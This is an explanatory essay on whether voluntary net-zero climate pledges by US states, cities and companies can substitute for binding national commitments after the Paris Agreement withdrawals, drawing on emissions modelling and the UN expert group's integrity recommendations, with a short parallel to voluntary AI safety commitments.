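# Voluntary Net-Zero Pledges as Substitutes for Binding Climate Commitments, and What Their Record Predicts for AI Safety Commitments

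## The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and the rise of net-zero pledges

The Paris Agreement is the main international treaty on climate change. Governments adopted it in December 2015, and it took effect on 4 November 2016. Its members aim to keep the rise in average global temperature well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement was made under an older treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose members meet every year at conferences numbered COP1, COP2 and so on.

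The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice. When President Donald Trump announced the first departure in June 2017, more than a thousand American cities, states, companies and universities promised to keep pursuing the agreement's goals without the federal government. Over the next few years, many companies worldwide adopted "net-zero" targets. These targets are voluntary pledges, which are public promises that no law requires anyone to make or keep. A binding commitment is a duty set by law or treaty, and breaching it has legal consequences.

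### What the treaty binds countries to

Each country in the Paris Agreement writes its own target, called a "nationally determined contribution" (NDC). The American NDC, submitted in 2015, was to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. Because of how the agreement was drafted, this target was largely non-binding, so the voluntary pledges of 2017 were not simply a weaker substitute for a binding commitment.

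Article 4.2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* requires each country to "prepare, communicate and maintain" successive targets, called nationally determined contributions (NDCs), that it intends to achieve. It also requires countries to "pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving" those targets. Other clauses require countries to submit a new target every five years and to account for their progress, but nothing in the text obliges a country to meet its target. The law professor Daniel Bodansky (2021) writes in *Paris Agreement*, a summary for the UN's legal library, that countries have no obligation to achieve their NDCs, which in that respect are not legally binding.

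The Paris Agreement falls between two earlier approaches. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding emission limits for developed countries and had a compliance system with an enforcement branch, but few countries would accept a second round of limits. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 was a purely political agreement, and some of its pledges were too vague to interpret. Paris is a treaty with binding reporting duties, but each country sets its own targets. It relies on publicity instead of enforcement: countries report every two years, outside experts review the reports, and other governments ask questions. Its compliance committee is meant to help countries rather than punish them. Bodansky credits this hybrid design with winning almost universal membership, but notes that the first round of targets, added together, fell well short of the temperature goals.

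In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, issued an advisory opinion that clarified what the Paris Agreement binds countries to do. The judges distinguished obligations of result from obligations of conduct. (A surgeon has an obligation of conduct to operate carefully, but no obligation of result to cure the patient.) Submitting and maintaining a target is an obligation of result, so a country that fails to do it is in breach. Working towards the target is an obligation of conduct, which requires best efforts but "not a guarantee" of success.

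However, the Court rejected some governments' argument that the content of a target was entirely their own business. It held that a target must reflect the country's "highest possible ambition" and that the measures behind it must be reasonably capable of achieving it. On this reading, a government breaks the treaty if it files a target and then does nothing about it, but not if it tries hard and misses. The opinion is not binding, although Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) describes its legal significance as "far from symbolic".

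The voluntary pledges of 2017 were a substitute for a target that no court could have ordered the United States to meet, but they could not replace the duties to keep a target on file, report on it and make a genuine effort to meet it.

### Out, in, and out again

Trump announced the withdrawal in the Rose Garden on 1 June 2017. According to the White House transcript, he said the United States would "cease all implementation of the non-binding Paris Accord", including its national target and its payments to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. Later in the speech he warned of "massive legal liability if we stay in". He was right that the target was non-binding, which is hard to reconcile with his warning about liability.

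The United States remained in the Paris Agreement for more than three years after announcing that it would leave. A country can give notice of withdrawal only three years after the agreement has come into force for it, and the exit takes effect a year after the notice, so the United States was a member until 4 November 2020. Throughout that period, its government had publicly dropped its national emissions target, the treaty's central instrument, and nobody had the power to make it reinstate the target.

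The response at home was quick. The governors of California, Washington and New York formed the U.S. Climate Alliance, a group of states that promised to uphold the agreement's objectives within their borders. It grew to 24 states and two territories, according to *Our Story*, a timeline kept by the coalition America Is All In. On 5 June a wider group of mayors, governors, university presidents, business leaders and investors published an open letter to the world, "We Are Still In". We Are Still In's launch notice lists 1,219 signatories. America Is All In later took over the campaign.

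In the *"We Are Still In" Declaration* (America Is All In, 2017), the signatories say they "will continue to support climate action to meet the Paris Agreement" and will "pursue ambitious climate goals". The letter sets no numerical targets or deadlines for them and has no reporting requirement.

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, announced America's Pledge in Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Mike Bloomberg Sends Statement to the United Nations*, issued when he passed on the declaration. The project would add up what states, cities and companies were doing and report the total to the UN as a "Societal Nationally Determined Contribution". He also said that the signatories would together cut US emissions by 26% by 2025, "just as we had pledged in Paris". Bloomberg and Governor Jerry Brown of California formally launched the project that July. We Are Still In gathered signatures and,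 from 2018, invited each signatory to record specific actions, while analysts at America's Pledge estimated how those actions would affect national emissions.

The coalition was large, but its organisers' figures need some care. In a paper for the UN climate talks in April 2018, We Are Still In counted more than 2,600 members representing 130 million Americans and $6.2 trillion, which it described as over half of US GDP. US GDP was then a little under $20 trillion, so $6.2 trillion was closer to a third. The launch notice gave the same $6.2 trillion when the coalition had half as many members. Later counts run to 3,800 signatories and $9 trillion, and the Center for Global Sustainability's *U.S. Program* page at the University of Maryland puts the eventual coalition at over 4,000 members, with nearly two-thirds of the population and nearly 70% of GDP. All of these figures measure the size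 of the membership, so a state with a large economy adds just as much to the total whether its emissions are falling or rising.

President Joe Biden began rejoining the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, and the United States was back in on 19 February. We Are Still In and America's Pledge merged the same day under the name America Is All In. That April the administration set a new national target of cutting emissions to 50–52% below 2005 levels by 2030. For the next four years the coalition worked alongside the federal government, lobbying for climate spending and helping its members claim the money.

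On 20 January 2025 Trump, back in office, began a second withdrawal by signing an executive order, Federal Register's *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (2025), that told the US ambassador to the UN to give notice at once. America Is All In reaffirmed its commitment to the agreement the same day. The order treats the exit as effective immediately on notification. But the UN keeps the treaty's records, and its notice, United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), dates the notification to 27 January 2025 and the exit to 27 January 2026.

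The administration went further this time, announcing on 7 January 2026 that it would leave 66 international bodies, including the UNFCCC itself and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, 2026). On 27 February 2026 it gave formal notice that it was leaving the UNFCCC, which takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026).

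As of December 2026, the United States has left the Paris Agreement but remains in the UNFCCC until February 2027. Only members of the UNFCCC can join the Paris Agreement, so after February a future president could not repeat Biden's thirty-day return without first rejoining the UNFCCC.

COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, illustrates what a coalition can and cannot do for an absent government. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reported that governors, lawmakers and former officials filled the venues and promised that the United States would return "with humility". According to Naharnet's *Democrats attend UN climate talks* (2026), they attended as observers and had no seat at the negotiating table.

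### Net zero, by way of a brewery

The idea behind most company pledges also comes from the treaty. Article 4.1 sets a global goal of achieving, in the second half of this century, a balance between greenhouse gas emissions and removals by "sinks" such as forests. This balance is called net zero. Climate scientists have since attached dates to it, and the first official review of progress under the agreement, which governments adopted in 2023, recognised that keeping to 1.5°C requires emissions cuts of 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, from 2019 levels, and net-zero carbon dioxide by 2050.

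The Paris Agreement sets global goals but doesn't define net zero for a single firm, so each firm has a good deal of room to decide what the term means.

A hypothetical brewery has emissions of 1,000 tonnes a year. It emits 120 tonnes directly by burning gas to heat its kettles and diesel in its vans, and these are its Scope 1 emissions. Generating the electricity it uses emits another 80 tonnes, which are Scope 2. The other 800 tonnes are Scope 3, the emissions of suppliers and customers, and come from farmers growing barley, factories making glass bottles, hauliers, and pubs keeping the beer cold. For many businesses, Scope 3 is by far the largest part.

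The brewery now pledges net zero by 2040. If the pledge covers only Scopes 1 and 2, it applies to 200 tonnes of emissions, a fifth of the total, and the brewery can meet it while the other 800 tonnes grow.

Suppose the owners are serious about the 200 tonnes. They set an interim target, meaning a target for an earlier year, of 100 tonnes by 2030. This matters because whoever signs a pledge for 2040 will probably have retired by then, and an interim target gives outsiders something to check in the meantime. The brewery buys electric kettles and renewable power, and by 2040 it is down to 20 tonnes that it cannot eliminate. It pays someone to take 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air and store it, so its emissions and removals balance.

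Buying carbon credits is a much cheaper route. A carbon credit is a tradable claim that a tonne of emissions was avoided or removed somewhere else, and a company that counts one against its own emissions is using it as an offset. The brewery could buy 200 credits this year from the owners of a forest who say they would otherwise have felled it, keep its gas burners, and announce that its operations are carbon neutral. If nobody was going to fell the trees, the credits do not represent any reduction in emissions.

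Real targets vary in these ways and some others. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (2025) lists scope, the size of the cut, the share of emissions covered, the number of years allowed, and whether the company counts total emissions or emissions per unit of output. A company can meet a target for emissions per unit of output, called an "intensity" target, while its total emissions rise. If the brewery cuts its emissions per bottle by 30% and sells twice as many bottles, its total emissions go up by 40%.

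Net zero has nonetheless become the usual corporate climate pledge. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) found that no more than 4.4% of sampled companies in any sector had set only a plain reduction target. Most companies with numerical goals had gone straight to a long-term net-zero commitment, often with interim milestones.

### Who organises the pledges

A handful of organisations recruit the pledgers and, to varying degrees, check what they promise.

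- C40 is a network of mayors of nearly a hundred of the world's largest cities, who share climate plans and agree to common standards for them.
- The Global Covenant of Mayors does something similar for towns and cities of every size, and in 2017 it was tracking the commitments of more than 7,400 of them.
- The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) assesses companies' targets against what climate science says is needed, and publishes the names of those it approves.
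- Race to Zero is a UN-backed campaign that started in June 2020 with 452 cities, 1,101 businesses, 549 universities and 45 large investors, all aiming for net zero by 2050 at the latest.
- The Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero brought together, in 2021, separate alliances of banks, insurers and investors that promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero, including a banking alliance that has since collapsed.

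None of them can fine a member. The strongest thing that any of them can do is strike a name off a list.

### Three views of what pledges are for

The organisers of the 2017 coalition believed that states, cities and companies could do the federal government's work in its absence. Their 2018 paper for the UN talks said that these actors "will—and must—fill the ambition gap". They based this on the coalition's size and on estimates of how much its members' actions could reduce national emissions.

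Critics call the same promises greenwashing, meaning that organisations present their climate conduct as better than it is. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had appointed an expert group to examine such pledges. At COP27 in 2022 he described net-zero targets that leave out a company's core polluting products as a "toxic cover-up". On this view the brewery's 200-tonne pledge is worse than no pledge, because it helps the brewery keep a good reputation that its 800-tonne problem ought to damage.

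Others care less about how much a pledge cuts emissions than about whether it leads to a law. Companies that have already promised to cut emissions have less reason to fight a rule requiring it, and some reason to want their competitors held to the same standard. The American coalition campaigned for legislation, backing a House climate bill in 2019 and the large federal spending packages of 2021 and 2022. It is just as easy to imagine pledges having the opposite effect, which researchers call crowding out, with politicians citing them as proof that no law is necessary.

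The same disagreement has arisen over artificial intelligence. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release and protect them from theft. Several frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have since published frontier safety frameworks, which set out which abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. No federal law required these promises when the first of them appeared.

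A developer in that position has much the same freedom as the brewery. It decides what the promise covers, how to measure it and when to rewrite it, all while competing with rivals. But its promise is harder for outsiders to check, because there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. Carbon dioxide has a standard unit, so an outsider with the brewery's gas bills can work out whether its emissions fell.

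## The case that states, cities and companies can fill the gap

American states control much of what determines the country's emissions. A state can order its utilities to buy renewable power, cap emissions from its power stations and regulate leaks from gas wells. Cities set zoning and building rules, and companies choose their electricity suppliers and vans. They all keep these powers when the federal government leaves the Paris Agreement, so it is reasonable to ask how much they could cut emissions without its help.

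The fullest case comes from Hultman, Clarke and colleagues, who did the modelling for Bloomberg's project America's Pledge. In *Fusing subnational with national climate action is central to decarbonization* (2020), they call non-federal action "a primary, and sometimes the sole driver of climate action" in the United States. They calculate that the states and cities committed to the Paris goals produced 68% of US GDP and 51% of US greenhouse gas emissions. As a separate country, these states and cities would have had the world's second-largest economy, behind only the whole United States.

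Places outside the coalition produced 32% of the country's GDP but 49% of its emissions, so they emitted about twice as much per dollar as places inside it. Much of the country's most carbon-heavy activity was in places that had made no pledge.

The coalition's supporters can point to how quickly its members' promises grew. In 2017 only Hawaii and 33 cities had committed to 100% clean electricity. Three years later, according to a retrospective by America's Pledge, 13 states, Puerto Rico and 165 cities had done so, and they were home to one in three Americans. But the coalition's organisers never thought this would be enough. The same retrospective ends with a plea that the federal government "must re-engage and lead". C40, the network of big-city mayors, similarly said at its 2019 summit that "no one is doing more than cities, but no one is doing enough." The most defensible version of the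 claim is that local action can close a good part of the gap and preserve progress until national governments resume their role.

### What the city networks ask of their members

C40 charges no fees and expects performance instead. Every member must write and carry out a climate plan consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Under the C40 Leadership Standards for 2025–2030, cities must also:

- deliver their city-wide emissions targets by 2030 or earlier, and end support for fossil fuels;
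- build climate targets into ordinary decision-making by 2030, including through a "climate budget";
- have their mayors promote climate action beyond the city.

This test is tougher than the earlier scorecard, C40 (2019), which gave a city points for completing an emissions inventory, setting a target and writing a plan. A city office could do all three on paper.

C40 reviews compliance every year. It lists a city that falls short for twelve months as inactive, and it can revoke the membership of a city that persistently fails. Dar es Salaam, Delhi, Durban and Vancouver were listed as inactive in May 2026 (C40, 2026). C40 cities, with their wider urban areas, are home to about 920 million people and produce about 23% of the world's economic output.

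The Global Covenant of Mayors is much larger and asks for less. Members earn a badge in three steps, by measuring their emissions, setting a target and drawing up a plan, but there is no badge for carrying out the plan. *The Urban Advantage* (2025), the Covenant's own report, lists 13,830 members in 148 countries. About two-thirds had earned an emissions badge, and about half, around 7,100, had drawn up a plan. The Covenant estimates that its members could cut emissions by 4.5 billion tonnes a year by 2050 if they meet their targets.

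C40 reports results as well as plans. It says that three out of four of its cities are cutting emissions faster than their countries, and that emissions have peaked in 73% of the cities for which it has data. These figures are encouraging, but a city that was already cutting quickly can easily meet C40's conditions, so only a comparison with similar cities outside the network can show the effect of joining.

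### Adding up the promises

Hultman and colleagues used an integrated assessment model called GCAM-AP to turn thousands of local measures into one national number. Integrated assessment models are computer models that link the economy, the energy system and land use, so that a change in one affects the others. GCAM-AP represents each of the 50 states.

1. They surveyed the policies and commitments of all 50 states, the 285 largest cities and a set of companies, and picked out the ones with the most effect.
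2. For each sector, such as electricity or buildings, they estimated what would happen up to 2030 with no policy at all.
3. They calculated the combined effect of the measures at each level, with all the cities together and all the states together.
4. They merged the levels within each sector and state, and removed the overlaps.
5. They converted the result into quantities that the model can use, such as terawatt-hours of renewable electricity or the number of electric cars on the road.
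6. The model then found, for each five-year period, the prices at which supply equals demand in every market, and from those the emissions of the whole economy.

Finally, they reran the analysis with different assumptions about growth, fuel prices, the cost of renewables and how much carbon the land absorbs, to get a range for each estimate.

The overlaps in step 4 can make a total badly wrong. Suppose a state emits 100 million tonnes (Mt) a year and passes a law that caps its emissions at 70 Mt. A city in the state pledges to cut 10 Mt, and a company in the city pledges to cut 5 Mt. An organiser who adds up the announcements gets 30 + 10 + 5 = 45 Mt, but the state's emissions fall by only 30 Mt.

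The company's 5 Mt are part of the city's 10 Mt, which are part of the state's 30 Mt. If the state enforces its cap with tradable permits, the company's and city's pledges may not reduce emissions any further. The city's power stations need fewer permits, so they sell the spare ones to a cement works elsewhere in the state, which then emits more. The state's total is still 70 Mt, though the pledges have affected where the cuts happen and who pays for them.

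The city's and company's pledges would count for more if they cut emissions outside the cap or led to a lower cap. The company might cut its 5 Mt at a plant in a neighbouring state that has no cap, which would make the true total 35. Or the city's success might persuade legislators to lower the cap to 60.

The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation that worked on America's Pledge, describes the problem of nested policies in *Expand the Role of Subnational Actors in Climate Policy*. WRI analysts built a tool with explicit assumptions about how state, city and business measures overlap, then fed the results into the national model, which accounted for overlaps between sectors. Hultman and colleagues likewise tried to credit each measure only with what it added to existing policy. Their totals are much better than a simple sum of announced reductions, but they depend on many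 judgements about what each actor would have done otherwise.

### What the models found

Hultman and colleagues estimated that measures already in place would bring US emissions to 25% below 2005 levels by 2030, with a range of 21–29%. Emissions were about 12% below 2005 levels when they wrote.

They then modelled a large expansion of state, city and business action with no new federal policy, which cut emissions by up to 37%. In that scenario, the leading states get 60% of their electricity from renewables by 2030, the middle group 40% and the laggards 20%. Coal falls to 7% of the country's generation, and electric vehicles take 61% of car and light truck sales. In 2025, electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles took nearly 10%. Adding determined federal action raised the cut to about 49%, and would require 75 gigawatts of new power capacity every year. The most the country had ever added in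 a year was 57 gigawatts, in 2003.

The same research centre at the University of Maryland has kept updating these estimates for America Is All In. The October 2025 update, *Pathways to 2035* (Zhao, Ordonez Olazabal et al., 2025), sorted states into three tiers for each sector by how likely they were to adopt ambitious policies, and ran three scenarios.

| Source | Year | Who acts | Cut below 2005 |
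|---|---|---|---|
| Hultman and colleagues | 2030 | Measures already in place | 25% |
| | 2030 | States, cities and companies expand theirs | up to 37% |
| | 2030 | The same, with a new federal push | 49% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2035 | Measures already in place | 35% |
| | 2035 | Leading states go further, the others move slowly | 44% |
| | 2035 | All states go further, and federal policy returns after 2028 | 56% |

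America Is All In led its announcement with the 56% figure, which depends on a future president and on states that have so far done little. The figure for what the coalition might achieve while the federal government is not taking part is 44%.

That number has fallen a long way. Eight months earlier, Zhao, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing U.S. Climate Action Under Federal Policy Rollbacks*, had put the potential of strong non-federal leadership at 54–62% by 2035, under varying degrees of federal rollback. The two scenarios are not identical, but local action had more potential when federal money supported it. Between the two studies, Congress ended many of the clean energy tax credits early, and the later study accounts for that.

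Bloomberg Philanthropies funded the October report, so it is useful to compare it with an outside estimate. The research firm Rhodium Group projected in 2025 that existing federal and state policy would cut emissions by 26–35% by 2035. The Maryland figure of 35% for existing policy is at the optimistic end of that range.

### Where emissions stand against the old targets

The Biden administration added a third national target, a cut of 61–66% by 2035, to those for 2025 and 2030. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2025* (2025) plots all three against its projections.

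Rhodium Group estimates that U.S. emissions rose 2.4% in 2025 to 18% below 2005 levels, at least eight percentage points short of the country's 2025 target of a 26–28% cut. A cold winter raised demand for heating, and higher gas prices pushed power companies back to coal. The United States was the only major economy whose emissions rose sharply that year, according to *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (Hersher, 2026). Climate TRACE (2026), which tracks emissions independently of governments, estimates that U.S. emissions fell slightly in the first half of 2026.

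*Taking Stock 2026*, Rhodium Group's latest outlook (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026), projects a 26–29% cut in emissions by 2030 under current policy, a little over half of the 50–52% target.

In 2017, Michael Bloomberg promised that the signatories would deliver the 26% cut by 2025. The actual cut was 18%, close to the forecasts. Rhodium Group had projected in 2017, before most of the new pledges, that emissions would be 15–18% below 2005 levels in 2025. Hultman and colleagues, who included many more state and local measures, projected 19%. A difference of a point or two is hard to interpret because a pandemic, a large federal spending law and a surge in electricity demand all intervened. Still, emissions were not well below these forecasts, as they should have been if the 2017 pledges had brought large cuts beyond existing policy.

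The coalition has filled a gap in federal emissions reporting. Lyon's *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas inventory* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency had failed to release its annual greenhouse gas inventory two years in a row, and that the Maryland centre produced its own. Gina McCarthy, a former head of the agency who now co-chairs America Is All In, had promised in its *Despite recent policy changes, report finds action by state and local governments* (2025) that the coalition would track and submit the country's progress if the government refused to.

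### State law or pledge?

Hultman and colleagues write in their abstract that "existing commitments alone" could cut emissions by 25%. To keep the estimate conservative, they left out every promise to cut emissions that had no binding mechanism behind it, so the figure does not measure the effect of everything the coalition's thousands of signatories have promised.

What they counted was mostly law:

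- renewable portfolio standards in 28 states, which oblige utilities to get a set share of their electricity from renewables;
- energy efficiency mandates in 20 states;
- requirements in ten states that a minimum share of new cars be zero-emission;
- the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power stations in nine Northeastern states;
- rules on methane leaks in seven states, and on refrigerant gases in three.

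They left out measures that look much more like the 2017 letter: the renewable energy goals of 142 cities, the efficiency targets of 40 cities, the plans of 13 cities to buy electric vehicles, recent commitments by 24 utilities, and voluntary programmes for oil and gas companies and supermarkets. None of these contributes to the 25%.

Excluding the state laws too leaves mainly coal plants that close because they lose money, some federal rules, and a fuel-efficiency deal between California and several carmakers. The coal closures are important because Zhao and colleagues attribute the country's 19% emissions cut over the past two decades primarily to burning less coal and using energy more efficiently. State law contributed to both, but so did cheap gas, and owners have reason to close unprofitable coal plants even without a pledge.

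The 37% scenario includes the voluntary pledges, but it also includes a great deal of new state legislation, such as higher renewable standards, wider electric vehicle mandates and methane rules in many more states. The scenario has no separate figure for the pledges, and their share is probably small given how much those laws contribute.

A governor's promise to uphold the Paris Agreement is voluntary, but utilities must by law meet a renewable standard that the same state's legislature passes. The modelling is good evidence that binding rules at a lower level of government can replace part of the missing federal policy, but it provides very little evidence about whether promises can. The project's own analysts seem to have understood this, as WRI says commitments are "only important if they are backed by concrete policies and measures".

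Defenders of the coalition can fairly reply that someone had to build support for the laws. Bernstein and Hoffmann (2018), in *The politics of decarbonization and the catalytic impact of subnational climate experiments*, describe how a local experiment can take root by making a policy seem normal, building the skills to run it, and creating a group of people with an interest in keeping it. A state with a clean power standard soon has regulators who know how to administer one and solar installers who will fight its repeal. A coalition can speed this up by letting a governor's staff copy a neighbour's bill and by making it embarrassing to back out.

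Some of the record supports this case. According to WRI, states with laws requiring 100% clean electricity accounted for 16% of national electricity demand in 2019, twice the share of the year before. The U.S. Climate Alliance has also held together through the second U.S. withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. *Global climate governance remains resilient under Trump 2.0* notes that the alliance's 24 members, which make up nearly 60% of the national economy, have reaffirmed a target of cutting emissions 50–52% by 2030.

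But the states that joined in 2017 were largely the ones whose voters and governors already wanted climate laws, and they might well have passed the same laws without a coalition. Research on city networks is mixed. Earlier studies found that membership of C40 or an older programme, Cities for Climate Protection, modestly increased the number of climate policies cities carried out, while signing the US Conference of Mayors' climate agreement did not.

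State law is also less independent of Washington than it must be for the argument to hold. The ten states' zero-emission car mandates rested on a federal waiver that let California set stricter vehicle standards than the national ones. Hultman and colleagues expected the mandates to avoid 139 Mt of emissions over the 2020s, but in their 2025 scenarios for existing policy, Zhao and colleagues assumed the waiver was gone.

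### Whether the members are in the right places

An older doubt about city networks is that the wrong cities join them. In *Cities to the rescue?*, Bansard, Pattberg and Widerberg (2016) asked whether such networks could partially substitute for binding international action. They reasoned that this would require members where emissions are high or growing fast, little double counting, targets beyond what governments had already agreed, and proper monitoring. They examined 13 networks with 7,677 member cities and regions.

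The networks did badly on almost all of this. Members clustered in Europe and North America, with few in the fast-growing economies of China, India and Brazil. Only four of the 13 networks had a numerical target for emissions. National governments had on average promised to cut emissions by 11.3% between 1990 and 2020, and only two of the four networks aimed for deeper cuts. The Western Climate Initiative, a group of American states and Canadian provinces, had a target of 15% below 2005 levels, which was 2% above 1990 levels. Nine networks had no reporting requirements.

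Only 288 members belonged to more than one network, so overlap between the networks was the smallest problem. Overlap with national governments is a bigger one. When Barcelona cuts its emissions, Spain's fall by the same amount, and Spain counts the cut towards its own target. A European city therefore helps to close the global gap only if it leads its country to cut more than it otherwise would. This objection is weaker for the United States, where the federal government no longer has a target to count a city's cuts towards.

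Some of these criticisms are out of date. Bansard and colleagues found no mandatory reporting in C40, which now reviews every member each year. The geographic spread of members has changed less. The European Union and Western Europe have 10,989 of the Global Covenant's members, or 79%, but most are small and together they account for only 22% of the people the Covenant covers. East Asia has 85 members, with a combined population of 81 million. C40 has done better there, with ten cities in mainland China as full members. Beijing and Shanghai are still observers because local rules or procedures require further approval before they can join.

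## The case that pledges without rules are greenwashing

By 2022 thousands of cities, companies and investors had net-zero targets, but they had no common definition of which emissions to count, how fast to cut them or which carbon credits they could buy instead. This made it hard to estimate what the pledges could achieve. On 31 March that year António Guterres set up his expert group to develop a common definition.

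The UN High-Level Expert Group examined the net-zero pledges of "non-state entities", its term for businesses, investors, cities and regions. Catherine McKenna, a former Canadian environment minister, chaired it. The 16 other members included Zhou Xiaochuan, a former head of China's central bank; Mary Nichols, a former head of California's air regulator; a board member of the insurer Allianz; the head of a Colombian coffee chain; and a former Greenpeace campaigner. The group consulted more than 500 organisations over seven months and published its report, *Integrity Matters*, at COP27 on 8 November 2022. The members endorsed the report's general thrust, though not every finding.

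The group attributed weak pledges to several causes, not only dishonesty. Some pledgers, it wrote, may never have meant to keep their promises and only wanted good press. Others had underestimated the task or understood net zero differently, and many were trying in good faith but lacked the knowledge or money to deliver. The group's ten recommendations cover all of these cases and can be sorted by the problem each one addresses.

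| Fault | Recommendations | What the group wants |
|---|---|---|
| The promise is vague or distant | 1 (pledges), 2 (targets), 4 (transition plans) | Leaders pledge in public, set targets for every five years from 2025, and publish a plan that ties spending and executive pay to them |
| The pledger pays others instead of cutting | 3 (credits) | Credits come on top of the pledger's own cuts and never count towards interim targets |
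| The rest of the business works against the promise | 5 (fossil fuels), 6 (lobbying), 7 (nature) | No new fossil fuel supply, no lobbying against climate policy, no deforestation in supply chains after 2025 |
| Outsiders cannot check it | 8 (transparency) | Annual public reports in a standard format, with independent verification |
| Poorer countries lack the money | 9 (investment) | Banks and multinationals invest more there and accept more risk |
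| Laggards can ignore all of this | 10 (regulation) | Governments make rules, starting with large corporate emitters |

The group based its recommended pace on climate models. Global emissions need to halve by 2030 and carbon dioxide emissions need to reach net zero by 2050, so a pledge should cut emissions at least that fast, and organisations that can move faster should.

### The red lines, with numbers

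McKenna's introduction to the report lists practices that disqualify an organisation from calling itself net zero, including setting a target for only part of its emissions.

A hypothetical firm emits 10 million tonnes (Mt) a year from its own operations (Scopes 1 and 2) and 90 Mt in its value chain (Scope 3). It cuts its operational emissions to 6 Mt, buys 6 Mt of carbon credits and advertises "net-zero operations". Its total emissions have fallen by 4%, from 100 Mt to 96 Mt. The advertisement would still be accurate if value-chain emissions grew by 5% in the meantime, to 94.5 Mt, which would raise the total to 100.5 Mt.

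Under the group's rules, the firm would have to cut its total emissions from 100 Mt to about 50 Mt by 2030. Eliminating its operational emissions would achieve a fifth of that cut.

McKenna also rules out targets that cover only emissions intensity, like the brewery's target for emissions per bottle. If a second firm meets a target to cut its emissions per unit by 30% while its output grows by 60%, its total emissions rise by 12%, since 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12. With a 30% cut per unit, total emissions fall only if output grows by less than 43%. To halve its total emissions while growing by 60%, the firm would have to cut emissions per unit by 69%.

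One reasonable defence of intensity targets is that if the second firm won its new customers from a dirtier competitor, global emissions may have fallen even though its own rose. But this cannot be checked from the firm's own figures, and if every company in a growing industry makes the same argument, the industry's emissions can rise while they all hit their targets. The group therefore accepts intensity targets only alongside absolute ones. Its caution looks justified. According to the UN High-Level Expert Group's progress review, *Integrity Matters* (2024), most of the 168 large emitters tracked by the investor initiative Climate Action 100+ had reduced their intensity over three years, but fewer were cutting emissions fast enough for 1.5°C.

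The ban on new fossil fuel supply is based on a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before it passes a given temperature. The group cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's finding that existing, planned and approved fossil fuel infrastructure would use up what remains. A new oil field then means missing the temperature goal or closing something else early. The group wants companies to stop exploring for oil and gas and expanding reserves, banks to stop financing these activities, and cities and regions to stop issuing permits. It sets a date for ending coal power (2030 in rich countries, 2040 elsewhere) but none for ending oil and gas production.

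An oil company might answer that if it stops drilling, someone else will drill instead. This argument is weaker against a rule that covers every producer, but it is fair when applied to a single company's pledge, and the group partly concedes it by warning against selling fossil fuel assets to new owners.

The last of these red lines concerns lobbying. Suppose our first firm cuts its operational emissions by 4 Mt but also pays a trade association that delays a climate law. If the law would have cut 10% from an industry that emits 500 Mt a year, each year of delay adds 50 Mt, over twelve times the firm's own cut. The group tells organisations to disclose which trade associations they belong to, press them to support climate policy and, if that fails, consider leaving. They should also publish the policies they would need to cut emissions in line with 1.5°C, which makes it harder for them to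 blame the government in general terms.

### Why credits do not count

The first firm can reasonably argue that the 6 Mt of credits it paid for should count, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. If the credits are real, the firm has brought about a cut of 10 Mt, not 4 Mt.

The group's main answer is that the seller's cuts are needed as well as the buyer's, because all the modelled routes to 1.5°C involve rapid, deep cuts in every sector. Suppose two emitters each emit 100 Mt and both need to halve their emissions, which would bring their total down to 100 Mt. If one pays the other to cut 50 Mt and counts the cut as its own, while the seller's government counts it towards its national target, the buyer and the government both report success, but the total is 150 Mt. The group does not forbid such sales, but it wants buyers to disclose whether a government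 can also count the credit.

It also objects to the quality of the credits. A good credit must be additional, meaning the emissions cut would not have happened without the money from its sale. It must also be permanent, and a forest credit fails that test if the forest burns down ten years after the sale. In 2022 buyers had no settled standard for either, and the group thought low prices were tempting companies to put off their own cuts.

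In *Nature Communications* in 2024, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues pooled the most rigorous studies of 2,346 crediting projects, covering about a fifth of all the credits issued until then. They estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real emission reductions. The estimate was 68% for projects that destroy HFC-23, a potent industrial greenhouse gas, while wind power projects showed no statistically significant reductions. At the average rate, our first firm's 6 Mt of credits would represent about 1 Mt of real reductions.

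The group still did not reject credits altogether. It encourages organisations that are meeting their interim targets to buy high-quality credits for their remaining emissions, as a contribution on top of their own cuts. It also sees credits as one way to get money to poorer countries.

### Why the group wanted regulation

The group called for regulation as well as better voluntary standards because it thought even the best voluntary standard would not reach most emitters. In 2022 two-thirds of the largest listed companies had no net-zero pledge, and only some of the rest had joined an independent initiative. Most privately held and state-owned companies had no target. A company that spends money on cutting emissions can also lose customers to one that does not, and only a rule that binds both removes that risk.

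There was also no international system for verifying net-zero pledges, and few of the initiatives that recruit pledgers had a clear way to remove members who failed to keep their promises. The UN climate secretariat has since started a voluntary pilot, described in the UNFCCC's *Net-zero Recognition Framework*, that publishes how closely each participating initiative's criteria match the ten recommendations.

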